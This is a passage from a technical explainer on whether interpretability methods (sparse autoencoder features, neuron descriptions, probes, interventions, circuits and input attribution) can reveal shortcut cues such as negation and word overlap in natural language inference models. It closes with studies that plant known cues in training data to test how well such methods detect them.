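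An explainer will usually produce a description for the other features too, even if no description in words fits them. The method based on weights, however, could reveal an NLI feature tied to *not*, but would probably miss one that tracks how many words two sentences share, because no particular word stands for overlap.

A unit's effect can also depend on how active it is. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. This shows that a direction can have several meanings, but not that directions usually do, because Hewitt trained this one to behave that way.

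### Features that stay silent

A description can fit every text that activates a feature and still be misleading, because the feature may not activate on many similar texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* introduces a test for this. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

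They deliberately left the descriptions out of the prompt. In early trials, adding a description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features did well, and 1,347 of them also had a description that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth.

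People then checked whether the new passages were really similar to the feature's real examples, without knowing which passages had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. So most of the failures occurred because the features did not respond to similar text, not because the new passages were too different.

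The 6% probably understates the problem for two reasons. First, the researchers kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, dropping those that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when their examples were shortened. Second, the new passages imitate examples that already activate the feature. Suppose a feature described as "negation" fires on *is not* and *are not* but never on *nobody*. The new passages would contain *is not* and *are not*, so the feature could still get a perfect score.

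Feature absorption is one known reason a feature fails to activate on text that fits its description. An SAE may have a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra, and the training penalty on active features is lower if only the specific one activates on text about algebra. An SAE could likewise learn a general negation feature that does not activate on *nobody* because *nobody* has its own feature.

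Low sensitivity leads researchers to miss shortcuts. If a researcher switches off the negation feature and the model still answers "contradiction" to hypotheses with *nobody*, the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't use negation as a cue. A larger SAE doesn't solve the problem, since average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew.

### Features that mix a cue with what it predicts

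Whoever trains an SAE must choose how many features may be active at a time, on average. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that setting this number too low makes the SAE blend concepts that tend to occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this using artificial data with known concepts. They made five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. The first tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE that could use two features at a time recovered all five concepts exactly. When they lowered the limit to 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each included part of the first, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the first concept tended not to occur with the others, their features included a negative amount of it.

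A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a negation is present in a hypothesis, and that the model also represents the pair as a contradiction in a fraction *q* of such cases. Both concepts have strength 1 and separate directions, but the SAE may use only one feature. If that feature stands for negation plus an amount *m* of contradiction, the average squared error is

$$q(1-m)^2+(1-q)m^2$$

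The error is smallest when *m* equals *q*. If 80% of hypotheses with a negation are contradictions, a pure negation feature leaves an error of 0.8, while one mixed with 0.8 of contradiction leaves 0.16. Training favors the mixture because its error is smaller.

The same thing happened in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger test, which used 50 concepts, about 11 of them present at once. When they allowed only five active features, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built to represent the concepts correctly. Every feature in the trained SAE was mixed to some degree. A limit of 18 active features also caused mixing but left many features correct.

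When a feature mixes concepts, it is hard to separate a cue from the content it predicts. If a feature described as "negation" also partly represents contradiction, switching it off will make the answer "contradiction" less likely even in a model that never uses negation as a shortcut, and the researcher would wrongly report one. The risk is probably greatest for an SAE trained on SNLI itself, where negation and contradiction occur together unusually often.

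Researchers can look for signs of mixing by measuring how similar the features' directions are, because mixed features share components. In the artificial data, the directions were least similar when the limit on active features was right. In Gemma 2 2B, small classifiers built on a few features did best at the limit this method favored. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features.

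### False discoveries in a large search

Searching thousands of features for those related to a label will turn up many by chance. With 32,768 features and a 5% significance test, about 1,600 would pass even if none were related to the label. Gardner and colleagues had the same problem when they tested 28,000 words, so they set a stricter threshold.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used another method, called knockoffs. For each feature, he created a fake one with the same correlations to the other features but no connection to the label. He then trained a classifier on real and fake features together and compared the weights it gave them:

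$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

Here *β<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of the real feature and *β̃<sub>j</sub>* the weight of its fake. If a feature has no connection to the label, it should beat its fake about as often as it loses. The number of features that lose by at least *t* is therefore an estimate of how many win by at least *t* through luck. Enkhbayar chose the smallest *t* for which

$$\frac{1+\text{number with } W_j\le -t}{\text{number with } W_j\ge t}\le 0.1$$

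so that about a tenth of the selected features, at most, should be false discoveries.

He applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film reviews from SST-2. From 32,768 SAE features, he took the 512 with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them.

The method doesn't establish that the other 383 features are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar calls them. When several features carry the same information, the classifier he used tends to give weight to only one, and detecting a weak connection may take more than 4,096 reviews. The 10% limit is also uncertain because the fakes may not be good copies. He drew them from a bell curve, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero.

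The method would be useful in a search for NLI shortcuts because it should remove many features that match a label only by accident. But shortcuts rely on real correlations in the training data, so a negation feature would easily pass whether or not the model used it to choose an answer. The first step, which keeps only the most active features, is a larger problem because it would probably exclude a feature that fires only on *nobody*, as Mu and Andreas's cutoff did.

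### Cues that look like reasoning

A feature can also have a label that suggests something sophisticated when it only tracks a few words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seem to represent reasoning. They found these features in the usual way, by comparing texts that reason step by step with ordinary web text and picking the 100 features whose activations differed most.

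They then took the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. A feature that really tracked reasoning should hardly respond. Ma and colleagues measured the response as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and called 0.8 or more large, 0.5 to 0.8 medium and 0.2 to 0.5 small. These are three of their 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, all with worked solutions to math problems as the reasoning text:

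| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |

Across all 22 combinations, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least slightly. This range somewhat favors critics of such features, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the one with the largest effect.

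Next they took 248 features that had not responded and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate a feature, and rephrased reasoning texts so that the feature would not activate. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

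That standard may be too strict for any single feature to meet, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their result is therefore better evidence that the labels are inaccurate than that the model doesn't represent reasoning at all.

They offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose that activations on reasoning text contain a cue of strength *a* in one direction, such as the word *wait*, plus a varied part of total strength about *b* spread evenly over *n* other directions. Under the sparsity penalty, the SAE in their simplified model shrinks the amount in each direction by *λ*/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Let *a* and *b* both be 1, *λ* be 0.4 and *n* be 100. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The varied part has only about 0.1 in each direction, which is below the cutoff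 of 0.2, so most of it disappears. The share of its squared strength that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

which comes to about 5%, compared with 64% for the cue.

This bias could help someone looking for NLI shortcuts, because an SAE may be more likely to have a clear feature for the word *not* than for the more complicated fact that two sentences can't both be true. But a feature that responds to *not* could get the description "contradiction between the sentences", and a reader would then mistake a shortcut for a sign of understanding. An easy way to check is to insert *not* into pairs where the hypothesis still follows from the premise. If the word activates the feature there too, the description is wrong.

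### Are neurons readable after all?

Absorption and the mixing caused by a wrong sparsity setting are faults of the SAE. Researchers could avoid them by studying neurons instead, if neurons were easy enough to describe, but in 2023 they seemed not to be. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project of the same year, said that about 1.7% of the neurons in it were interpretable by the most generous measure.

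Cammarata now thinks this picture was largely wrong. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main function, though many also respond more weakly to related things. Around 7% have two connected functions, and the remaining 2% to 4% are still unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many of the weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

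Much of the argument is about what counts as related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees a single concept that grew in steps, though someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron a mixture. He makes a similar argument about the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks it detects a V shape they share.

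For shortcut detection, a neuron's offshoots may matter more than its main function. For example, a neuron might mainly detect that two sentences conflict but also respond weakly to the word *nobody*. By Cammarata's standard, it would probably count as having one function and a related offshoot. But the response to *nobody* could be the shortcut, and a description of the main function would omit it.

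In an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap instead measured which concepts a neuron adds to the model's internal state when it fires. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire didn't mention John. An NLI neuron that fires on both *nobody* and *sleeping* might likewise seem to respond to unrelated words until someone sees that it pushes toward contradiction in both cases.

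Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read a neuron's contribution. This method estimates how a small change inside the model would affect its output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version.

Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model reaches an output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Keyword search is a fair comparison for shortcut detection too, since searching for *not* and *nobody* takes almost no effort.

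The claims have also drawn criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings are understood. testingthewaters raises the concern that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, which is similar to the concern about BERT, and asks for tests on unusual text such as gibberish and malicious prompts. The equivalent for NLI would be to write descriptions from ordinary SNLI pairs and score them on HANS.

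The number of neurons is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of activations in most of their model's neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep the increase in error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

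This doesn't test whether each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study next. But it means that even with an accurate description of every neuron, a person looking for a shortcut would have far too many descriptions to read and would need another way to find the few neurons that affect the answer.

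## Evidence from probes and interventions inside NLI models

An accurate description of a unit does not show that the model uses the unit or that using it causes mistakes. Researchers have tested for both inside NLI models.

### Reading, removing and swapping information

"The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Without *not*, the entailment would fail, because the children might be holding some other plant. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) use this example in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. To reason correctly about such pairs, a model has to work out how the two nouns are related, then reverse the relation if the sentences contain *not*. Researchers can look for the noun relation inside a model in several ways.

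In probing, researchers record the activations at one place in the model on many pairs. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these activations whether the second noun is more specific than the first, as *flowers* is, or more general. If the probe works on new pairs, the activations encode the relation. But this test doesn't involve the model's answers, so it can't show that the model uses the relation.

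Researchers can also ablate that location, often by replacing its activations with their average. A large drop in accuracy means the model uses something stored there, though not necessarily the noun relation.

An interchange intervention is a form of patching that tests a specific prediction. In a second pair, "A man is walking a pug" entails "A man is walking a dog", and the second noun is more general. Researchers run the model on both pairs and copy the activations at the chosen place from the pug pair into the run on the plants pair. If the model stores the noun relation there and uses it, it should now treat *flowers* as more general than *plants*. Because of the *not*, its answer should then change from entailment to neutral.

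### Four tests of one skill

Geiger and colleagues made 2,678 such pairs by replacing a noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one. In 1,202 of them, *not* reverses the relation. The correct label is entailment for half of the pairs and neutral for the rest, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | BERT model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge set, pairs without *not* | Trained on SNLI | 94.4% correct |
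| Challenge set, pairs with *not* | Trained on SNLI | 2.2% correct |
| Pairs with *not* and unfamiliar nouns | Also trained on other pairs with *not* | 90.0% correct |
| Probes for the noun relation | Also trained on other pairs with *not* | Relation readable at 34 of 36 places |
| Interchange interventions | Also trained on other pairs with *not* | Swaps worked as predicted within a group of 98 pairs |

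The 2.2% means that BERT almost always answered as if *not* were absent. Training on MNLI as well, which has about 18,000 pairs with a negation in both sentences, hardly changed the results, so the failure probably isn't just due to SNLI having only 38 such pairs.

For the third test, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT further on pairs with *not*, then tested it on pairs in which different nouns had been replaced. A model that had only memorized pairs of nouns would fail. BERT passed and still scored 90.5% on SNLI.

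Geiger and colleagues then chose the most promising location in this retrained model, the third layer at the hypothesis's noun, and made swaps there for every combination of two pairs, about seven million in total. The largest group in which every swap worked as predicted had 98 pairs, and three others had 63, 47 and 37. Groups this large would almost never arise if the swaps had random effects, but the largest contains less than 4% of the dataset. They note that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, which their search would have missed.

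The last three tests indicate that the retrained BERT had learned the noun relation and how to reverse it, though the interventions confirm this for only a small part of the data. The challenge set indicates that training on SNLI alone had not taught BERT the reversal. But Geiger and colleagues did not probe or intervene on the model that failed, so their study doesn't show whether an internal test could have distinguished it from the retrained one. A probe for the noun relation probably could not, because the original BERT needed that relation to score 94.4% on the pairs without *not*.

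Explanations of individual units might also miss this kind of fault, because BERT's mistake was to ignore a word, and there may be no unit whose description would reveal that.

### Information that a model does not use

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned interchange interventions into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Researchers write down the steps they think a network follows and match each step to a place in the network. They then check whether swaps in the network change its output in the same way that the corresponding swaps in the written steps would.

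A tiny network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, illustrates why probes are not enough. It computes three internal values and combines them like this:

$$\text{output} = 0\cdot(x+y) + 1\cdot(x+y+z) + 0\cdot z$$

The first value has a weight of zero, so changing it does nothing to the output. A probe could still read *x* + *y* perfectly from it, which might mislead an observer into concluding that the network adds *x* and *y* first, and then *z*.

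Swaps were more discriminating than probes on a difficult NLI dataset with sentences full of words like *every*, *some* and *no*. BERT scored 88.5% on it, and a BiLSTM scored 46.3%. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the relation between the objects of the two sentences passed the swap test within a group of 383 pairs for BERT, but only seven for the BiLSTM. In BERT, probes could detect this relation at nearly every place Geiger and colleagues examined, while swaps worked at only a few. The interventions therefore distinguished the good model from the bad one, but they tested for a correct method of reasoning specified in advance and would not have identified the BiLSTM's shortcuts.

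Trained NLI models can contain information that does not help them predict labels. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on about 70,000 MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the models choose a label. A probe on one of these models still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same type of model trained on equally many ordinary pairs.

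Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained one type of model on all of MNLI starting from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Likewise, a negation probe could succeed on an NLI model just because the model inherited information about negation from pretraining.

UNMASK's ten cues, of which Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT used nine and RoBERTa six, allow a rough estimate of how often such a finding would mislead. Suppose that both models encode all ten. This is an assumption, though a plausible one for cues as simple as shared words and negation. Someone who treated every encoded cue as used would then raise these false alarms:

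$$\text{BERT: } \frac{10-9}{10}=10\% \qquad\qquad \text{RoBERTa: } \frac{10-6}{10}=40\%$$

The observer would also report the same ten shortcuts for both models, although RoBERTa seems to use fewer. One false alarm for each model is doubtful because it concerns the cue with only 27 test pairs. RoBERTa's other three are better supported, since removing those cues changed its probabilities by less than three percentage points on average, with no clear effect in any of the three training runs. False-alarm rates would probably be higher for an unselected list of cues, because the search kept only cues that strongly predicted a label.

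Researchers who look for a single neuron can also miss information that a model uses. In a Harvard course paper, *Probing for Neurons that Encode and Exploit Negation in BERT*, Ross, Sullivan and Seltzer negated the premises of 6,341 MNLI pairs, which changed more than half of BERT's "entailment" answers. They then copied activations between the original and negated versions, one neuron at a time, in the last three layers. No neuron had a noticeable effect. Even the neurons that best distinguished negated premises responded in much the same way to contradictions without a negation. The information may be spread over groups of neurons, which they did not test.

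### Models that resist a cue can encode it more clearly

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that training a model to resist a cue usually makes the cue easier to read from the activations. This suggests that encoding a cue is not a sign of a bad model. They tested several methods that, like the one Ravuru and Srivastava used, rely on a weak model to capture the cues.

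Their probes tried to detect the cues behind two of the HANS shortcuts, word overlap and subsequence. To measure how easily a probe could do this, they calculated how much it would shorten a message listing the correct answers:

$$C=\frac{\text{bits needed without the activations}}{\text{bits needed with the activations}}$$

For example, 1,000 equally likely yes-or-no answers take 1,000 bits to send. If *C* is 4, using the activations reduces this to 250. The 250 bits include those needed to learn the probe, so a cue that is present but hard to extract gets a lower *C*.

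These are some of their results for MNLI. Each HANS score covers the pairs on which the corresponding shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| BERT model | Word overlap: *C* | HANS | Subsequence: *C* | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before NLI training | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary NLI training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Debiased, product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Debiased, focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

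All eight debiased models did better on HANS than the ordinary model and encoded both cues more clearly. Someone who treated clear encoding of overlap as a bad sign would therefore have ranked the ordinary model best among the trained models, although it did worst on HANS.

The pattern has exceptions. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated how clearly models encoded a cue with how much they improved on harder test data, for seven combinations of cue and dataset. Six of the correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, but the one for negation words in MNLI was −0.26. Each is based on only six to eight models, so the exact values mean little. Two of the debiased models trained on SNLI improved on HANS while encoding overlap less clearly.

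Debiasing can make cues harder or easier to read. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that its own method, DCT, made several cues in SNLI harder to read, while the other methods it tested on MNLI made several cues easier to read.

Mendelson and Belinkov write that a more readable bias is "not necessarily a bad trait". One possible reason is that a model has to detect that two sentences share all their words before it can use this as a cue to check the word order.

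### Good models can depend on cue detectors

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found evidence for this kind of dependence in *The Heuristic Core*. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between word positions. An attention head is larger than a unit as defined here, but it can also detect cues, for example by linking each word of the hypothesis to the same word in the premise.

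They trained a BERT model on MNLI that did much better on parts of HANS than the one McCoy and colleagues had tested. It correctly classified 86.7% of the pairs with a swapped subject and object, while the earlier BERT had classified none correctly. They then looked for smaller networks inside the model by replacing the outputs of some of its 144 attention heads with averages. An optimization procedure chose which heads to replace this way so that the smaller network's answers stayed close to the full model's. They ran the procedure twelve times at each of two target sizes, with different random seeds.

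Networks with half of their parts removed scored within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on HANS varied widely. On one kind of conditional, they ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One network got 41.4% of the swaps and 18.0% of these conditionals right, while another got 19.5% of the swaps and 50.2% of the conditionals right. With 70% of the parts removed, the networks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI, but almost all of them failed nearly completely on the difficult parts of HANS.

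Nine heads were in all 24 networks, including those that did fairly well on HANS and those that failed. If the 70% had been a random choice, the expected number of heads shared by just the twelve smallest networks would have been

$$144 \times 0.3^{12} \approx 0.00008$$

This rules out chance, but the procedure had the same goal every time, so it would tend to keep the same useful heads regardless of what they detect. The heads' attention patterns are better evidence that some of them detect a shallow cue. Four of the nine mostly link words that occur in both sentences. Others link each word to the previous or next one, or to the marker between the sentences.

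If these heads only produced a shortcut, removing them from the full model should improve its score on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues mostly found the reverse:

| Heads removed from the full model | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Conditional | Clause after a verb like *believed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
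| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| That head and two others from the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
| Head 10 in layer 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% | 38.7% |

Removing three of the heads almost eliminated the model's ability to handle swaps, while its MNLI score fell by only 2.9 points. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that other heads use the shallow information from these heads to compute something more complex. Removing the head in the last row, however, improved two of the HANS scores, so that head might contribute to a shortcut. Its attention pattern alone would not have distinguished it from a useful head.

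A model can therefore contain and use an overlap detector yet still overcome the overlap shortcut on many pairs. Even a large ablation effect doesn't establish that the detector causes mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava encountered a similar problem when they erased cue-encoding directions from the models' activations. On BERT, this lowered MNLI accuracy by about 15 points, so they judged the method ineffective there.

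The study also bears on whether signs of a shortcut appear during training before the failure does. BERT's score on MNLI leveled off early, while its scores on HANS began to rise much later. When Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a copy saved just before that rise, they found the same nine heads. Someone who found the overlap heads at that point could have correctly inferred that the model was failing on swaps, but the failure didn't last. HANS would have revealed it at the same point, so finding the heads would have given no earlier warning.

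The results were similar but weaker for RoBERTa, whose smaller networks shared eleven heads. Removing the most important one lowered its score on HANS pairs with an added prepositional phrase from 93.2% to 73.9%. The results for GPT-2 were less consistent. Removing one of its shared heads raised its score on the conditionals from 47.4% to 57.6%, while removing either of two others lowered it to 34.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions to models with seven billion parameters or more.

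### Does the same circuit explain every example?

Bhaskar and colleagues trained another BERT model to recognize paraphrased questions, and five of the nine heads also appeared in every smaller network they found in it. These heads may therefore match words in many tasks, so we learn little about NLI in particular by finding them. Individual neurons might be more specific to NLI, but a neuron that matters for one sentence pair might not matter for another.

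Li and Subramani (2026) measured both problems in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* A circuit is a set of model parts that researchers consider responsible for a behavior. They studied five language models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions but not NLI. For each example, they estimated every part's effect on the answer and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

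They called circuits consistent if most of the parts selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed a task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. They did all this with two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP:

| Parts examined | Share of an example's parts in the task's circuit (median), EAP-IG / RelP | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, EAP-IG / RelP |
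|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

The large parts recurred across examples, but removing them damaged other tasks nearly as much. The neurons were more specific to a task, but few recurred. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested SAE features, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

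If NLI models behave similarly, tracing one wrong "contradiction" to a few neurons may explain only that mistake. A mistake caused by *nobody* could involve mostly different neurons from one caused by *never*, even if both look like the same negation shortcut in the model's outputs. Still, removing the few neurons that did recur greatly reduced accuracy on most of the tasks, so recurring neurons would be a sensible place to start.

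The circuit found also depends on the method. For heads and MLP blocks, the average IoU between the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task was only 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, with an average IoU of 0.56. Nobody knows exactly which parts these models use for each task, so the disagreement alone can't show which method is more accurate.

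## Evidence from planted shortcuts, where the right answer is known

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in an ordinary NLI model, so researchers can't count how many a method misses. Instead, they can plant a cue that predicts the label in the training data, train a model, and confirm that its answers depend on the cue. They can then count how often explanations of this model miss the cue, and how often explanations of a model trained without it raise a false alarm.

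The main studies use film reviews, biographies and images, so their results apply to NLI only indirectly. They also differ in whether the person using the explanations knows the planted cue. If the person knows it, the study tests whether an explanation can confirm a suspicion. Only studies that withhold the cue test whether an explanation can reveal a shortcut before anyone has thought of a test for it.

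### Made-up words as known cues

Input-attribution methods score each word of an input by its influence on the model's answer. They don't describe units, but people also use them to look for shortcuts, so they are a natural baseline. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested four of these methods on BERT and a BiLSTM in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*.

Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data and used them to make three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In another, one token determines the label only if a specific other token is also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determines the label. They inserted these tokens at random places in copies of real examples, labeled the copies according to the cue, and added them to the training data, increasing its size by 20%.

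The models trained with the cues did use them. On test examples whose labels depended only on the cue, every model trained with the cue scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by 0.6 points or less on average, so those tests would not have revealed the shortcut.

The measure of success was precision, the share of the cue's tokens among the highest-scoring tokens. These are the lowest and highest values across two sets of film reviews and a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not:

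| Model and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BiLSTM, gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| BiLSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
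| BiLSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| BiLSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The first two methods use the gradient with respect to each word's vector, and integrated gradients averages this gradient over many steps from a blank input to the real one. LIME hides random sets of words, up to 3,000 times in these tests, and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the answer.

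Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of the tokens in the BiLSTM's two-token cues. Gradient times input was perfect for the BiLSTM's one-token cues and poor for BERT's. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of BERT's gradient instead of measuring its length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Someone with an unfamiliar model would therefore not know which method to trust without first planting a cue of the suspected kind.

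Bastings and colleagues left out overlap and grammatical cues because highlighted words are a poor way to show them. If a method highlighted every word of "The doctor paid the actor", a reader could not tell that the model was responding to the repetition of words from the premise. Unit-level explanations could have an advantage here, because describing a unit as "high overlap" would identify the cue directly.

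### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue and traced it through the language model GPT-2. They used software to find actors' names in IMDB film reviews and cut each review to two sentences, around a name where possible. They then chose two actors arbitrarily and put one's name (the "Good" name) into some positive reviews and the other's (the "Bad" name) into some negative ones. In one version, these were Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, respectively.

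The planted names appeared in just 0.3% of the training set, or 72 reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues trained four models, each with a different pair of names, and tested them on about 10,000 reviews with the names swapped:

| Review | Original name | Name that fits the label | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 87.4% | 33.4% |

The average drop in accuracy from a misleading name was

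$$\tfrac12\big[(84.1-54.3)+(69.9-33.4)\big]\approx 33 \text{ points}$$

Eshuijs and colleagues used patching on 200 positive reviews that contained the Bad name to find which parts of the model were responsible for the shortcut. They replaced the name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens, then copied activations from this version into the original run, one part at a time. Head 11.2, an attention head in the last layer, had the largest direct effect on the answer, and heads 10.10 and 10.6 had smaller effects. More patching showed that these heads depended mainly on the MLP blocks, especially the first, which seem to retrieve information about the name.

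GPT-2 reads from left to right, so what it computes at the name can't depend on the words that follow. The heads, which are in the last layers, move information favoring one label from the name to the end of the text, where the model gives its answer. Information from the later words is also available there. Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as deciding before it has processed the whole review, but the decision is early only in the sense that it comes from information at an early place in the review.

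These parts accounted for much, but not all, of the shortcut. In one model, replacing a random name with the Bad one lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. When Eshuijs and colleagues kept the random name and copied in only the circuit's activations from the Bad-name run, accuracy fell by 11.0 points, or 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, where the Bad name helps, the circuit reproduced 11.4 points of the 16.6-point gain, or 69%.

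### From heads back to words

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this result into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the set *H* of heads whose output strongly favors one label, then scores each token *i*:

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i)=\sum_{(l,h)\in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\!\left(x^{\,l-1}_i\,W^{l,h}_{VO}\right)$$

Here *A* is the attention weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives token *i* when computing its output at the final position *T*. The product in parentheses is what the head would copy from that token, and LD converts it into a difference between the two labels' scores. A token scores high only if the head both attends to it and copies label information from it. With invented numbers, a name with a weight of 0.6 and a label difference of 5 would score 3, while a word with the same label difference and a weight of 0.02 would score 0.1.

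The test checked whether the scores could separate the planted name from a random name in the same 1,000 reviews. HTA and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff without knowing the answer. It also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

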